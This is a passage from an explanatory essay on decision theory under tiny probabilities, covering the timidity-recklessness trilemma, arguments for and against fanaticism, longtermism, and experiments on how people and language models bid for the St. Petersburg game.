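Each trade looks attractive, since it offers ten times as much life and cuts the odds of getting it by only 0.1 per cent. But someone who makes all 50,000 trades gives up a certain year of life and will almost certainly die that night. An expected-utility maximiser that values every year equally would make every trade, because each one multiplies its expected years of life by 9.99.

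### Why one of three things must give

An agent that takes all the trades is reckless, meaning that for any sure good and any positive probability, it would give up the sure good for that probability of some finite payoff.

An agent that stops partway is timid. More exactly, a theory of value is timid if, however strictly one defines a "slight" drop in probability, there is some payoff with a slight drop in its probability that no finite increase in the payoff can offset.

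Every theory that is not timid must be reckless, provided that its rankings are transitive, meaning that an option that beats B also beats everything that B beats. The proof is short:

1. Take any sure good, and any tiny probability p.
2. If the theory is not timid, some larger payoff with a slightly lower probability is better than the sure good. Some still larger payoff with a slightly lower probability again is better than that, and so on.
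3. A finite number of slight drops brings the probability down to p.
4. By transitivity, the last payoff, at probability p, is better than the sure good. The theory is therefore reckless.

Step 3 can take the probability below any barrier, even one that smaller and smaller drops would only approach. Once the probability is close enough to the barrier, one slight drop reaches it and another goes below it.

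The only other way out is to give up transitivity, as the philosopher Larry Temkin does. One could then say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour this, though they think it is fair to take it more seriously after seeing the problems with the alternatives. Someone who actually prefers the first ticket to the last also risks a money pump, since the devil could charge for the whole round of trades and then sell back the original ticket.

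Of the approaches already described, tail discounting and a ceiling on utility are timid, while unbounded utility is reckless and usually remains so under Buchak's risk-weighted theory.

### What timidity costs

A defender of timidity could say that a slight drop in the chance of something enormous is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas therefore give an example in which the payoff is unlikely to begin with. A timid agent might think that a raffle with a 10 per cent chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number of lives, however large.

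Now suppose an engineer can redesign the machine to save 10,000 lives, except that one time in a hundred it will malfunction and save only 999. A second redesign would leave the chance of malfunction unchanged, but the machine would save 100,000 lives if it works and 998 if it malfunctions. Each further redesign likewise multiplies the lives saved by ten if the machine works, and saves one fewer if it malfunctions. After 1,000 redesigns, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives when it works and nobody when it malfunctions. The raffle now offers a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, which the agent thinks no better than the original raffle. So the agent must reject at least one redesign, even though each looks clearly worthwhile.

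Timidity can also make a decision depend on events the agent can't affect. If value has a ceiling and enough good things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the world may already be near that ceiling. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then add little value.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every timid theory has a similar consequence, whether or not it caps utility. For example, suppose that utility cannot exceed 1,000 and that n happy lives are worth 999.999. There is an even chance that a distant galaxy contains n happy lives. People here can choose between a small project, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of creating n happy lives, and a large project, which has an even chance of creating N happy lives, where N can be arbitrarily large.

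| | Probability 1/2 | Probability 1 in 100,000 | Otherwise | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | n far away | 0 | 0 | 499.9995 |
| Small project | n far away | n here | 0 | 500.0095 |
| Large project | n far away and N here | 0 | 0 | at most 500 |

The large project is 50,000 times as likely to succeed and can create far more lives, yet the small one has the higher expected utility because the large project succeeds only when the distant galaxy is already full of happy people. Such a coincidence is unlikely in practice, so the example is better evidence against timidity as a principle than against any decision a timid person is likely to make.

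A ceiling also produces extreme caution when a lot is at stake. Suppose a coin toss gives someone 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. They can raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years by accepting one more second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the ceiling, the ceiling implies that they should refuse. Tail discounting avoids this result, because heads and tails are both too likely to ignore, but it requires equally extreme caution near its cut-off.

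A floor on utility makes an agent incautious about very bad outcomes. The agent might face a coin toss that brings 10¹⁰ years of misery on heads and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is already about as bad as anything can be, the agent would accept 10⁸⁰ years on heads to avoid the one second on tails.

Timid agents still take some long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a Utopia whose historians report a wonderful past but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. Its people must choose between an act that gives everyone alive a modest benefit if the records are true and an act that gives that benefit to only a few people if the records are false. Suppose that with a good past the world is within a millionth of a util of its maximum value, so helping everyone can add no more than that, while with a terrible past helping a few people would add a tenth of a util. Even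 if the chance of a conspiracy is one in 10,000, helping the few adds at least ten times as much expected utility.

Kosonen adds that if the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, a planner whose utility has a ceiling can prefer a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some. Suppose the planner's utility equals total welfare up to a ceiling of 10. One policy gives Ann and Bob 10 units each if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Another gives 9.9 units to Ann alone on heads and to Bob alone on tails. The first policy is better for both people, since each gets an even chance of 10 units rather than 9.9. But its expected utility is 5 and the second policy's is 9.9, so the planner chooses the second.

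### What recklessness costs

Unbounded utility already conflicted with prospect-outcome dominance, because it makes the St. Petersburg game better than every prize the game could pay. Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness itself leads to this conflict, even without expected utility theory.

They build a generalised St. Petersburg gamble one prize at a time, starting from one happy year. If the agent is reckless, some prize is so good that a ½ chance of it is better than that year for certain. A second prize is so good that a ¼ chance of it is better than the first for certain, and so on with chances of ⅛, 1/16 and less. For someone who values all years equally, the first three prizes could be 3, 13 and 105 years. The gamble pays the first prize with probability ½, the second with probability ¼, the third with probability ⅛, and so on without end.

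By outcome-outcome dominance, an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. So the whole gamble is at least as good as a ⅛ chance of 105 years with nothing otherwise, which is better than 13 years for certain. The same reasoning works for every prize, so the gamble is better than any prize it offers. By prospect-outcome dominance, it would then be better than itself. A reckless agent must therefore give up one of the two dominance principles. Moving from expected utility to Buchak's theory doesn't avoid this if the agent is still reckless.

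Recklessness also revives Pascal's Wager. For any finite good and any probability p, however small, a reckless agent prefers a chance p of some large finite payoff to the finite good. An infinite payoff, such as eternal happiness, is better than the large finite one, so a chance p of it is at least as good as a chance p of the finite payoff. By transitivity, the agent must prefer a chance p of eternal happiness to the finite good.

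This argument doesn't involve multiplying anything by infinity, so it avoids the usual objections to infinite utility. The agent only has to be reckless about finite periods of happiness and think that endless happiness is better than any of them.

A small extra premise also deals with the objection that tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is as good as wagering. The premise is that if one plan is better than another in some cases and equally good in the rest, it should be better overall. Suppose one plan gives a 2 per cent chance of heaven and nothing otherwise, another gives a 1 per cent chance of heaven and a splendid earthly life otherwise, and the first succeeds whenever the second does. The plans are equally good in the cases where both succeed. In the remaining cases, the first still has about a 1 per cent chance of heaven and the second has none, so a reckless agent, who prefers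 any chance of heaven to any earthly good, prefers the first. If that agent accepts the extra premise, they must always choose the higher chance of heaven, whatever earthly goods they give up.

This might change everyday behaviour less than one would expect. Bostrom has suggested that the best way to pursue infinite value may be much the same as the best way to pursue finite value. A flourishing civilisation would be good in itself and well placed to discover an infinite payoff, if there is one. But the agent's reasons would be peculiar. It would avoid smoking mainly to live until someone discovered how to provide infinite value, and only to a small extent because lung cancer is awful.

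The two aims could also conflict. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant future in which people are nearly certain that infinite payoffs are impossible. These people can either build a utopia or spend their resources looking for an infinite payoff. A reckless civilisation would probably keep looking, even as it grew more certain that it would fail, and never build the utopia.

Someone who believes that timidity is correct might still end up reckless. Suppose people should treat uncertainty about what is valuable like any other uncertainty, and should prefer an option if every theory they consider possible ranks it at least as high and one ranks it higher. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that their utility is a weighted sum of the utilities in those theories. If utility has no ceiling in even one theory, the sum has no ceiling either. For example, if someone gives a weight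 of 0.999 to a utility that never exceeds 1,000 and 0.001 to the number of lives saved, a large enough number of lives still outweighs everything else. Someone who dislikes this result can instead follow the theory they think most likely, as the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman recommend.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that recklessness, which it calls fanaticism, is the least bad choice. In the main example, a donor has $2,000 to give. Giving it to a bednet charity is certain to prevent one death from malaria. Giving it to researchers has a minute chance of leading to a way to run conscious minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If that worked, infinitely many blissful lives might follow. Wilkinson accepts that funding the research is better, even if its chance of success is 1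 in 10¹⁰⁰.

Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson distrusts their intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate was 1 in a million. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. These results show that people are bad at telling small probabilities apart, but not whether they give the small chance too much or too little weight in a case like the donor's.

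Wilkinson also answers two arguments for discounting small probabilities. Smith had argued that decision rules must tolerate a small error, so a rule that lets people ignore probabilities of zero should also let them ignore any probability below some threshold. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need its own margin of error, which would double the threshold, then triple it, until people could ignore everything. Monton had argued that nobody lives long enough for long shots to succeed. Wilkinson grants that this has some force when people act for themselves. But he replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and among enough of them even very long shots will sometimes succeed.

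The positive case for fanaticism begins with scale. Suppose an anti-fanatic holds that no payoff at a probability of 1 in 1,000 is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If some payoff at that probability is better than saving one life for certain, then multiplying both payoffs by 1,000 reverses the ranking, although the two choices have the same structure. If no payoff at that probability is better than any certain benefit, however small, then somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and certainty there must be two almost equal probabilities such that the slightest benefit at the higher one is no worse than an astronomical benefit at the lower one.

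Agents with a ceiling on utility are in the first position, and tail discounters are in the second. Someone who accepts a ceiling will say that scale obviously matters. Wilkinson answers that it matters for apples or dollars, but not for value itself. If each extra life adds the same amount of value, there seems to be no reason to judge a gamble over thousands of lives differently from the same gamble over single lives.

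Wilkinson's most elaborate argument uses Tarsney's discovery that uncertainty about the rest of the world can make one option stochastically dominate another. Suppose an anti-fanatic thinks that a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number of lives is no better than saving one life for certain, and is very unsure how much happiness there was in the Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilisation about which little is known. If this uncertainty is broad enough and has thick enough tails, the long shot stochastically dominates the sure thing once they add the Indus Valley's happiness to the value of both. They must then say the long shot is better.

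Years of archaeology could remove the uncertainty. Whatever number the archaeologists found would add the same amount to both options, so the anti-fanatic would go back to thinking the long shot is no better. The anti-fanatic knows this before anyone starts digging, yet still has to favour the long shot until the research is finished. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

### Russell tests the premises

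In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds that the principles behind the arguments from distant galaxies and from the Indus Valley also count against fanaticism.

The galaxy argument relies on separability, the idea that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better. Russell refutes it with the linked St. Petersburg tickets, this time with happy lives as prizes. Tickets X and Y each had the same odds as Z, but together they always paid 2 more than two copies of Z. Suppose that X and Y now each create one life fewer. Z then stochastically dominates both, so separability implies that Z here with a copy of Z in a distant galaxy is better than X here with Y there. But the two pairs always create the same total number of lives.

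But the two pairs always create the same number of lives, so if only the number of lives matters, a result would have to be better than itself.

The galaxy argument needs separability only for gambles with finitely many outcomes, and this restricted version leads to no contradiction. But Russell finds the restriction hard to justify. People find separability plausible because distant events seem irrelevant, and that reason applies equally to gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

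The Indus Valley argument has a worse problem. Wilkinson assumes that if one option would be no better than another whatever the answer to some question turned out to be, then it is no better now. Lin's tickets violated a similar principle, and if fanaticism is true, two independent generalised St. Petersburg gambles violate this one. Suppose each prize in the second gamble is slightly larger than the corresponding prize in the first. Then the second stochastically dominates the first and must be better. But the first gamble is better than any prize the second could pay, so by Wilkinson's assumption the second is no better than the first. Together, the assumption and stochastic dominance imply that fanaticism is false.

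Russell then looks for a weaker assumption that fanatics can accept, and tries a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, which covers only questions with finitely many answers. This principle implies that an agent must be reckless about gains or about losses, given stochastic dominance, some further assumptions about how outcomes compare, and the principle that a known, fixed background makes no difference.

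A simple utility function shows why. Let n be the number of happy lives minus the number of unhappy ones, and let the utility be −2⁻ⁿ. An outcome with n = 0 scores −1, one happy life scores −½, two score −¼, and no number of happy lives scores more than 0. This ceiling protects the agent from improbable promises of huge rewards. Adding ten happy lives to every outcome divides all the utilities by 1,024, which never changes a ranking, so the agent can also ignore ancient Egypt, as Wilkinson would wish. But ten unhappy lives score −1,024, twenty score about −1 million, and there is no floor, so improbable threats can still exploit the agent: it thinks a one-in-a-billion chance of 50 unhappy lives is worse than 20 unhappy lives for certain.

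Russell describes several ways out. A person could reject fanaticism and let known facts about distant places affect their choices. They could instead suppose that there is a limit to how much value a galaxy can hold, so that extra happiness in one place, however great, can't always make up for a loss in another. They could also keep fanaticism and accept that some attractive principles hold only in finite cases. Russell thinks it is too early to be confident in any of these views.

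Tarsney recommends that people who dislike fanaticism allow some options to be neither better nor worse than each other. An agent may then take or refuse the devil's trade. Such a view is timid by Beckstead and Thomas's definition, because it does not rank every trade as an improvement. But it never requires anyone to turn down a better chance of a larger prize.

### Is formal decision theory optional?

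In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel adds a fourth option to the trilemma, which is to stop applying formal theories to cases like the devil's. He points out that physicists use quantum mechanics and general relativity without having reconciled them, and that people made rational choices for hundreds of thousands of years without any decision theory. Many supporters of decision theory already admit that it fails for the St. Petersburg game. Schwitzgebel would disregard its advice when probabilities fall below some threshold, but he refuses to say exactly what that threshold is.

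In the comments, Richard Chappell objects that anyone with settled dispositions about all the devil's trades will be reckless, timid or non-transitive, whether or not they have formalised those dispositions. Schwitzgebel replies that it is reasonable not to commit in advance. A person who met the devil would have to rethink so much else, including whether someone who lived for 10⁵⁰⁰ years would still be the same person, that nobody can know now what the best answer would be.

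That is a sensible attitude for a human who will never receive the offer. But the trilemma still holds, because whatever the person finally did would be reckless, timid or inconsistent. The attitude also doesn't help an agent that has to act on a fixed rule, like the agent in Yudkowsky's original story.

### A mugger without magic

People do receive offers a little like the devil's. In Balfour's dialogue, a stranger in a pub asks a modern descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. He adds that the brewery also develops vaccines and needs another £2 to keep the electricity on until its vaccine is ready.

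Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and, if it is, the brewery story a one-in-a-million chance of being true. The chance that both are true is therefore one in a quadrillion. According to published estimates the stranger has brought, the Earth may stay habitable for a billion years, and a constant population of a billion would add up to about 10 quadrillion lives over that time. The pint therefore saves ten lives on average.

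Pascal objects that there is a 99 per cent chance humanity will go extinct before then anyway. That reduces the value of the pint to a tenth of a life. At the stranger's figure of 20,000 days to a life, a tenth is 2,000 days, but the stranger says 200, and Pascal pays.

Unlike Bostrom's mugger, who could name any number he liked, this stranger is limited to 10 quadrillion lives, so Pascal could escape by doubting him more. At a credence of 10⁻²², the pint would be worth about half an hour of life, even ignoring the risk of later extinction. But the stakes are harder to dismiss because they no longer depend on the stranger's word.

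They don't depend on the stranger being there, either. He warns Pascal that the future of humanity will go on mugging him after he leaves. If Pascal drives to a shop near an embassy, he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that the other shop's bright orange branding might make an important customer angry enough to start one. The stranger replies that the two risks are very unlikely to be exactly equal. With so many lives at stake, even a minute difference outweighs the price of groceries.

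### Are far-future causes the same kind of case?

Longtermism is the view, held by some philosophers and donors, that the far future matters most in deciding how to do good. Its supporters often give priority to preventing human extinction. Russell quotes an estimate by Bostrom that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one in a million million million million would be better than saving 100,000 lives directly. Anyone who chose that reduction in risk over saving the lives would almost certainly give up 100,000 lives without preventing a catastrophe.

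How far longtermism depends on such figures is disputed. Tarsney (2022) modelled how the effects of an action become harder to predict further into the future. The case for longtermism looked strong for someone who maximises expected value and doesn't mind relying on minuscule probabilities. But on some plausible views about the world, most of longtermism's advantage came from those probabilities.

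Supporters reply that the risks themselves aren't tiny. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. One donor makes only a tiny difference, as does one voter. A single vote might have a one-in-10-million chance of deciding a US presidential election, but few people would call voting a case of Pascal's Mugging.

The comparison works only if the whole effort has a reasonable chance of success. Suppose donors make ten million grants of $7,000, for a total of $70 billion. If each grant independently has a one-in-10-million chance of preventing extinction, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. If each has a one-in-a-trillion chance, that falls to one in 100,000. Paying 10,000 of Bostrom's muggers was far less likely than that to produce even one reward.

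Voting also differs from some far-future work because a voter knows which candidate the vote will help. Research meant to reduce a risk could increase it, and without evidence about which is more likely, a donor is in the same position as Pascal choosing between shops.

Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that even people who discount small probabilities should care about the far future. Tail discounting doesn't remove extinction from the calculation, because extinction is probably not at either end of the range of outcomes. The future has a real chance of being better than extinction, and a real chance of containing so much suffering that it is worse.

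Discounters might ignore the more extravagant possibilities, such as settling other galaxies, and so count far fewer future lives. Kosonen calculates that AI safety work could still do more good than a malaria charity, which Kosonen estimates would save about 2.5 lives with $10,000. If $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, then $10,000 lowers it by 1 in 10 billion, which is worth more than 2.5 lives if more than 25 billion future lives are at stake. With a population of 11 billion people who each live for 80 years, humanity would have to survive for only about 265 years for the safety work to do more good.

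A discounter can still object that a one-in-10-billion chance of making a difference is far below any sensible threshold. Kosonen compares the donor to someone in charge of one of many defences against an approaching asteroid. Each defence is cheap and very unlikely to work, but together they would almost certainly stop it. If everyone ignored their own small chance, nobody would launch a defence. Kosonen concludes that, plausibly, people should consider the probability that the whole group will succeed.

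It isn't obvious why someone who cares only about outcomes should do so. A donor controls one donation and can't choose the group's chance of success. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser doesn't need to consider the group, because it counts one chance in 10 billion at its full value, but this also leaves it with no defence against the mugger.

Even the group's probability may be too small for some discounters. Kosonen considers 1 in 100,000 a conservative figure for a billion dollars. This is above the threshold of 1 in 144,768 that the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet proposed, but below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. A donor who followed Buffon would therefore have to count the whole billion dollars as useless, unless they included more donors in the group or thought the money would achieve more.

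## Experiments on what people and language models pay

Many arguments about these problems rely on claims about what a sensible person would do. Experimenters have tested one such claim, that people would pay very little to play the St. Petersburg game. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people or language models receive a mugger's offer.

Nobody could pay the largest prizes in the St. Petersburg game, so most experimenters limit the prizes or ask people to imagine playing. Neugebauer accepted the risk of owing more than anyone could pay, and auctioned a game with unlimited prizes to a class in Hannover, with a bag of cash on display.

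### What people bid

Benjamin Hayden and Michael Platt gave 20 students at Duke University $5 or $10 each, then waited a week so that the students would see the money as their own. In *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox* (2009), they report that the students' median bid was $1.75 for a game with prizes of $1, $2, $4 and so on. The median bid was $1.50 among another 220 people who only imagined playing.

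In *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*, Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008) offered 30 people in Magdeburg nine coin-tossing games to play with their own money. The maximum number of tosses ranged from one to nine. A game paid €2 if heads first came up on the first toss, €4 if on the second, €8 if on the third and so on, and nothing if heads never came up. A game of at most n tosses pays n euros on average, and the price was 25 cents less than that. Someone who valued every euro equally would have accepted all nine.

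Neugebauer ran auctions in which the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid and then played the game. In a separate survey, researchers asked people in a student restaurant how much they would pay at most to play. The prizes in both started at €1.

| Study | People | Money at stake | Largest prize | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayden and Platt | 20 | Real | No limit | Median bid $1.75 |
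| Hayden and Platt | 220 | Imaginary | No limit | Median bid $1.50 |
| Cox and colleagues | 30 | Real | €2 to €512 | 87% accepted the one-toss game, 53% the five-toss game and 17% the nine-toss game |
| Neugebauer, Hannover auctions | About 130 | Real | €250 to no limit | Median bids €1.50 to €2.01 |
| Neugebauer, Hannover survey | 361 | Imaginary at first | €10 to €1,000 | Median bids €1 to €3 |
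| Neugebauer, Granada auctions | About 230 | Real | €16 to €1,024 | Median bids €1.10 to €2.00 |

These figures are far below the $25 that Hacking thought few people would pay. Some are too low for any theory of risk to explain. In Hayden and Platt's imaginary game, 40 of the 220 people offered less than the $1 they were certain to win. Neugebauer set aside an earlier round of auctions because the median bids were below the smallest prize. Some people may have misunderstood the game, suspected a trick or disliked gambling.

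Hypothetical bids can also be higher than what people would actually pay. After the Hannover survey, the researchers offered to sell people the game for €5. Only 19 of the 99 people who had said they would pay at least that much bought it.

### Why the bids are low

Diminishing utility is the textbook explanation for low bids, but in its usual form it predicts higher bids than people make. Under Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function, anyone with a fortune of €2,000 should have accepted all nine games in Magdeburg. Bernoulli also counted future earnings as part of a person's fortune.

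Hayden and Platt tested the same explanation by changing the size of the prizes. Under logarithmic utility, someone who owns $1,000 would value a game that starts at $1 at about six times its smallest prize, and a game that starts at one cent at about nine times. People bid about one and a half times the smallest prize in both cases.

That result doesn't rule out diminishing utility for people who ignore what they already own when they value a prize. If their utility is the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth twice its smallest prize to them, whatever the scale. Limiting the prizes barely changes that value, which is €2 for an unlimited game and €1.96 for one capped at €32.

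Hayden and Platt found that people bid more for each game when offered 10, 100 or 1,000 games instead of one. They think this result also counts against diminishing utility, which they argue predicts the opposite. But the prediction depends on the utility function. For someone who applies the logarithm to the winnings alone, one game is worth $2 and two games are worth about $2.41 each, because a good result in one can make up for a bad result in the other.

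Doubt about whether the bank can pay is a weaker explanation for people's low bids. The largest prize in Magdeburg was €512, which the experimenters could presumably afford, yet most people refused the longer games. Hayden and Platt cite a calculation by the economist Colin Camerer for a player who thinks the bank has $1 billion and who minds losing a dollar twice as much as they enjoy winning one. This player would still pay up to $17.55 for a game that starts at $2. At the rate people bid in the experiments, they would offer about $3 for such a game.

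Hayden and Platt propose that people bid roughly the median prize, which lies between $1 and $2 because half of all games pay $1 and the rest pay more. Capping the prizes doesn't change the median prize. As the cap rose from $8 to $32,768, the average payoff rose from $2.50 to $8.50, but the median bid stayed at $1.50 or $2. Typical winnings per game rise when people play many games, which fits the higher bids for repeated play.

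Participants' comments give the idea some support. Of 254 comments, 105 mentioned the chance of a particular result, while only eight mentioned diminishing utility and eight doubted the offer. But Hayden and Platt's count of 105 includes a person who bid $8 because it gave "a 12.5% chance of at least breaking even". That person considered probabilities but didn't bid the median.

A similar rule of thumb is to bid whatever the game would pay if it lasted two tosses, its average length. *Experts, Novices, and the St. Petersburg paradox* (Bottom, Bontempo and Holtgrave, 1989) found that this rule fitted the bids of both students and professionals. Training in statistics or economics evidently did not make people bid like expected-value maximisers, though no money was at stake.

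Neugebauer's survey fits neither rule well. The median bid was €1 when the largest prize was €10, €2 when it was €16, and €3 for every cap from €32 to €1,000, even though the median prize and the two-toss prize are the same in all these games. Neugebauer concludes that people ignore prizes with a probability below 1/32, much as Nicolaus Bernoulli had suggested.

An experiment with waiting times suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The economists Eike Kroll and Bodo Vogt offered to shorten people's wait by a few minutes if they played a St. Petersburg game that added minutes to the wait instead of paying money. In the nine-toss version, players saved nine minutes, and the delays with a probability of at least 1/32 added only five minutes on average. Anyone who ignored the less likely delays should have been glad to play, but people became less willing to play as the number of tosses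 increased.

Hayden and Platt add that in other experiments people often exaggerate small probabilities. The 1/32 figure is therefore safer to read as describing bids in one kind of game than as a general threshold. People may respond to whatever stands out. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, Hong, Fan and Wang (2026) found that people choosing between investments relied on obvious features, such as how much an investment raised the chance of a sale, unless they could see the full list of outcomes and probabilities.

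### Twenty-eight language models

In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 language models for the most they would pay to play a game with prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on. The models, released between December 2024 and April 2026, include Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All are older than the strongest models of December 2026. In most cases, the researchers switched off the mode in which a model reasons before answering.

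Each model answered 30 times at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words) and ten times at a temperature of 0. Huang and colleagues took the median of each model's answers as its bid. Of the 28 models, 26 gave finite bids at temperature 0.7, with a median of $10, and 25 did at temperature 0, with a median of $20.

Huang and colleagues describe such bids as resembling human caution, but the bids are five and ten times the smallest prize, while Hayden and Platt's participants bid less than twice the smallest prize. The prompt may also have influenced the models, because it gave 10, 20 and 100 as examples of how to write an answer.

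The low bids don't come from ignorance of the mathematics. Huang and colleagues left out models that couldn't calculate the game's expected value. When they asked the remaining 28 to state the expected value before bidding, 23 still gave finite bids.

The models' behaviour changed when the prompt included a limit on the game or on the player's money. Huang and colleagues call a response "computationally rational" if it goes straight to the limit that the arithmetic suggests:

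| Change to the game | "Computationally rational" response | Models at temperature 0 | Models at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after 20 tosses | $21, the exact expected value | 25 | 26 |
| 100 games, with $10,000 to spend | $100 a game | 15 | 13 |
| One game, with $100 or $10,000 to spend | All the money | 13 | 13 |
| Player has a low-, middle- or high-paid job | An infinite bid | 0 | 0 |

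These counts also include some infinite or impossible bids.

Stopping the game after 20 tosses can only make it worse for the player, yet it raised the typical bid from $10 or $20 to $21. A dealer could exploit a model that bids $10 for the full game and $21 for the shortened one, if the model would also sell at about those prices. The dealer could sell it the shortened game for $21, buy the full game from it for a little over $10, and keep the difference.

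The responses to the spending limits look more like those of the agent in the thought experiments. A player who pays $100 for each of 100 games spends the whole $10,000 and has less than a 2 per cent chance of getting it back. A player who pays $10,000 for a single game has a one in 8,192 chance of making a profit. The experiment can't show whether the models reasoned that an infinite expected value justifies any price or just repeated a number from the prompt.

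Only five models bid more when the player had $10,000 than when the player had $100, without bidding everything, which Huang and colleagues consider the human response to wealth. When the player's job was sorting farm produce, nursing or managing computer systems, only four models at temperature 0 and six at 0.7 bid more as the pay rose. Neugebauer's survey gives some support for expecting people to bid more as their income rises. In games with a largest prize of at least €32, the amount people said they would pay was about 75 cents higher for each step up in income category.

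The standard for the 20-toss game is less convincing. Huang and colleagues count a response as human-like only if the model bids less for it than for the full game. But Hayden and Platt found that capping the prizes hardly changed people's bids, so a model that behaved like those people could fail the test. Huang and colleagues didn't test their own prompts on people.

Adding the words "Imagine you are a human" made the models' responses a little more human-like. At temperature 0, the number of human-like responses rose from 13 to 27 out of 112 (four tests for each of 28 models), but 73 responses stayed in the same non-human category. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, had a more mixed effect. When Qwen models with and without this training were compared at temperature 0, the training lowered 25 of 48 bids and raised the number of human-like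 responses from two to five out of 42. At temperature 0.7, that number fell from three to one. The comparisons covered only three pairs of models, all from one family, so the results may not hold for others.

In more ordinary gambles, several models follow expected value closely. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 took 99 per cent of gambles with a higher expected value than a sure alternative and 3 per cent of those with a lower one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 84 and 11 per cent. The older GPT-4o mini took 83 per cent of the better gambles but 54 per cent of the worse ones.

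### What a low bid leaves open

A person who bids $2 for the St. Petersburg game may still have unbounded utility, because Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function has no upper limit and can produce the same bid. How people value money also doesn't show how they value other things, such as saving lives.

Low bids are also weak evidence of how someone would answer a mugger. The most likely prizes in the St. Petersburg game are enough on their own to justify a bid of a few dollars, whereas a mugger offers only a remote prize and can ask for as little as $5. Hiller and Hasan consider the mugging a deeper problem than the St. Petersburg game.

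The models' all-or-nothing bids are equally weak evidence that they have unbounded utility, since the same models usually bid $10 or $20 when the prompt didn't say how much money they had. A more direct test would keep the price and a tiny probability fixed while raising the number of lives at stake. If a person or model refused at every number, that would be some evidence that their utility is bounded or that they ignore probabilities below some threshold. The experimenter would also have to vary the probability to tell these two explanations apart.
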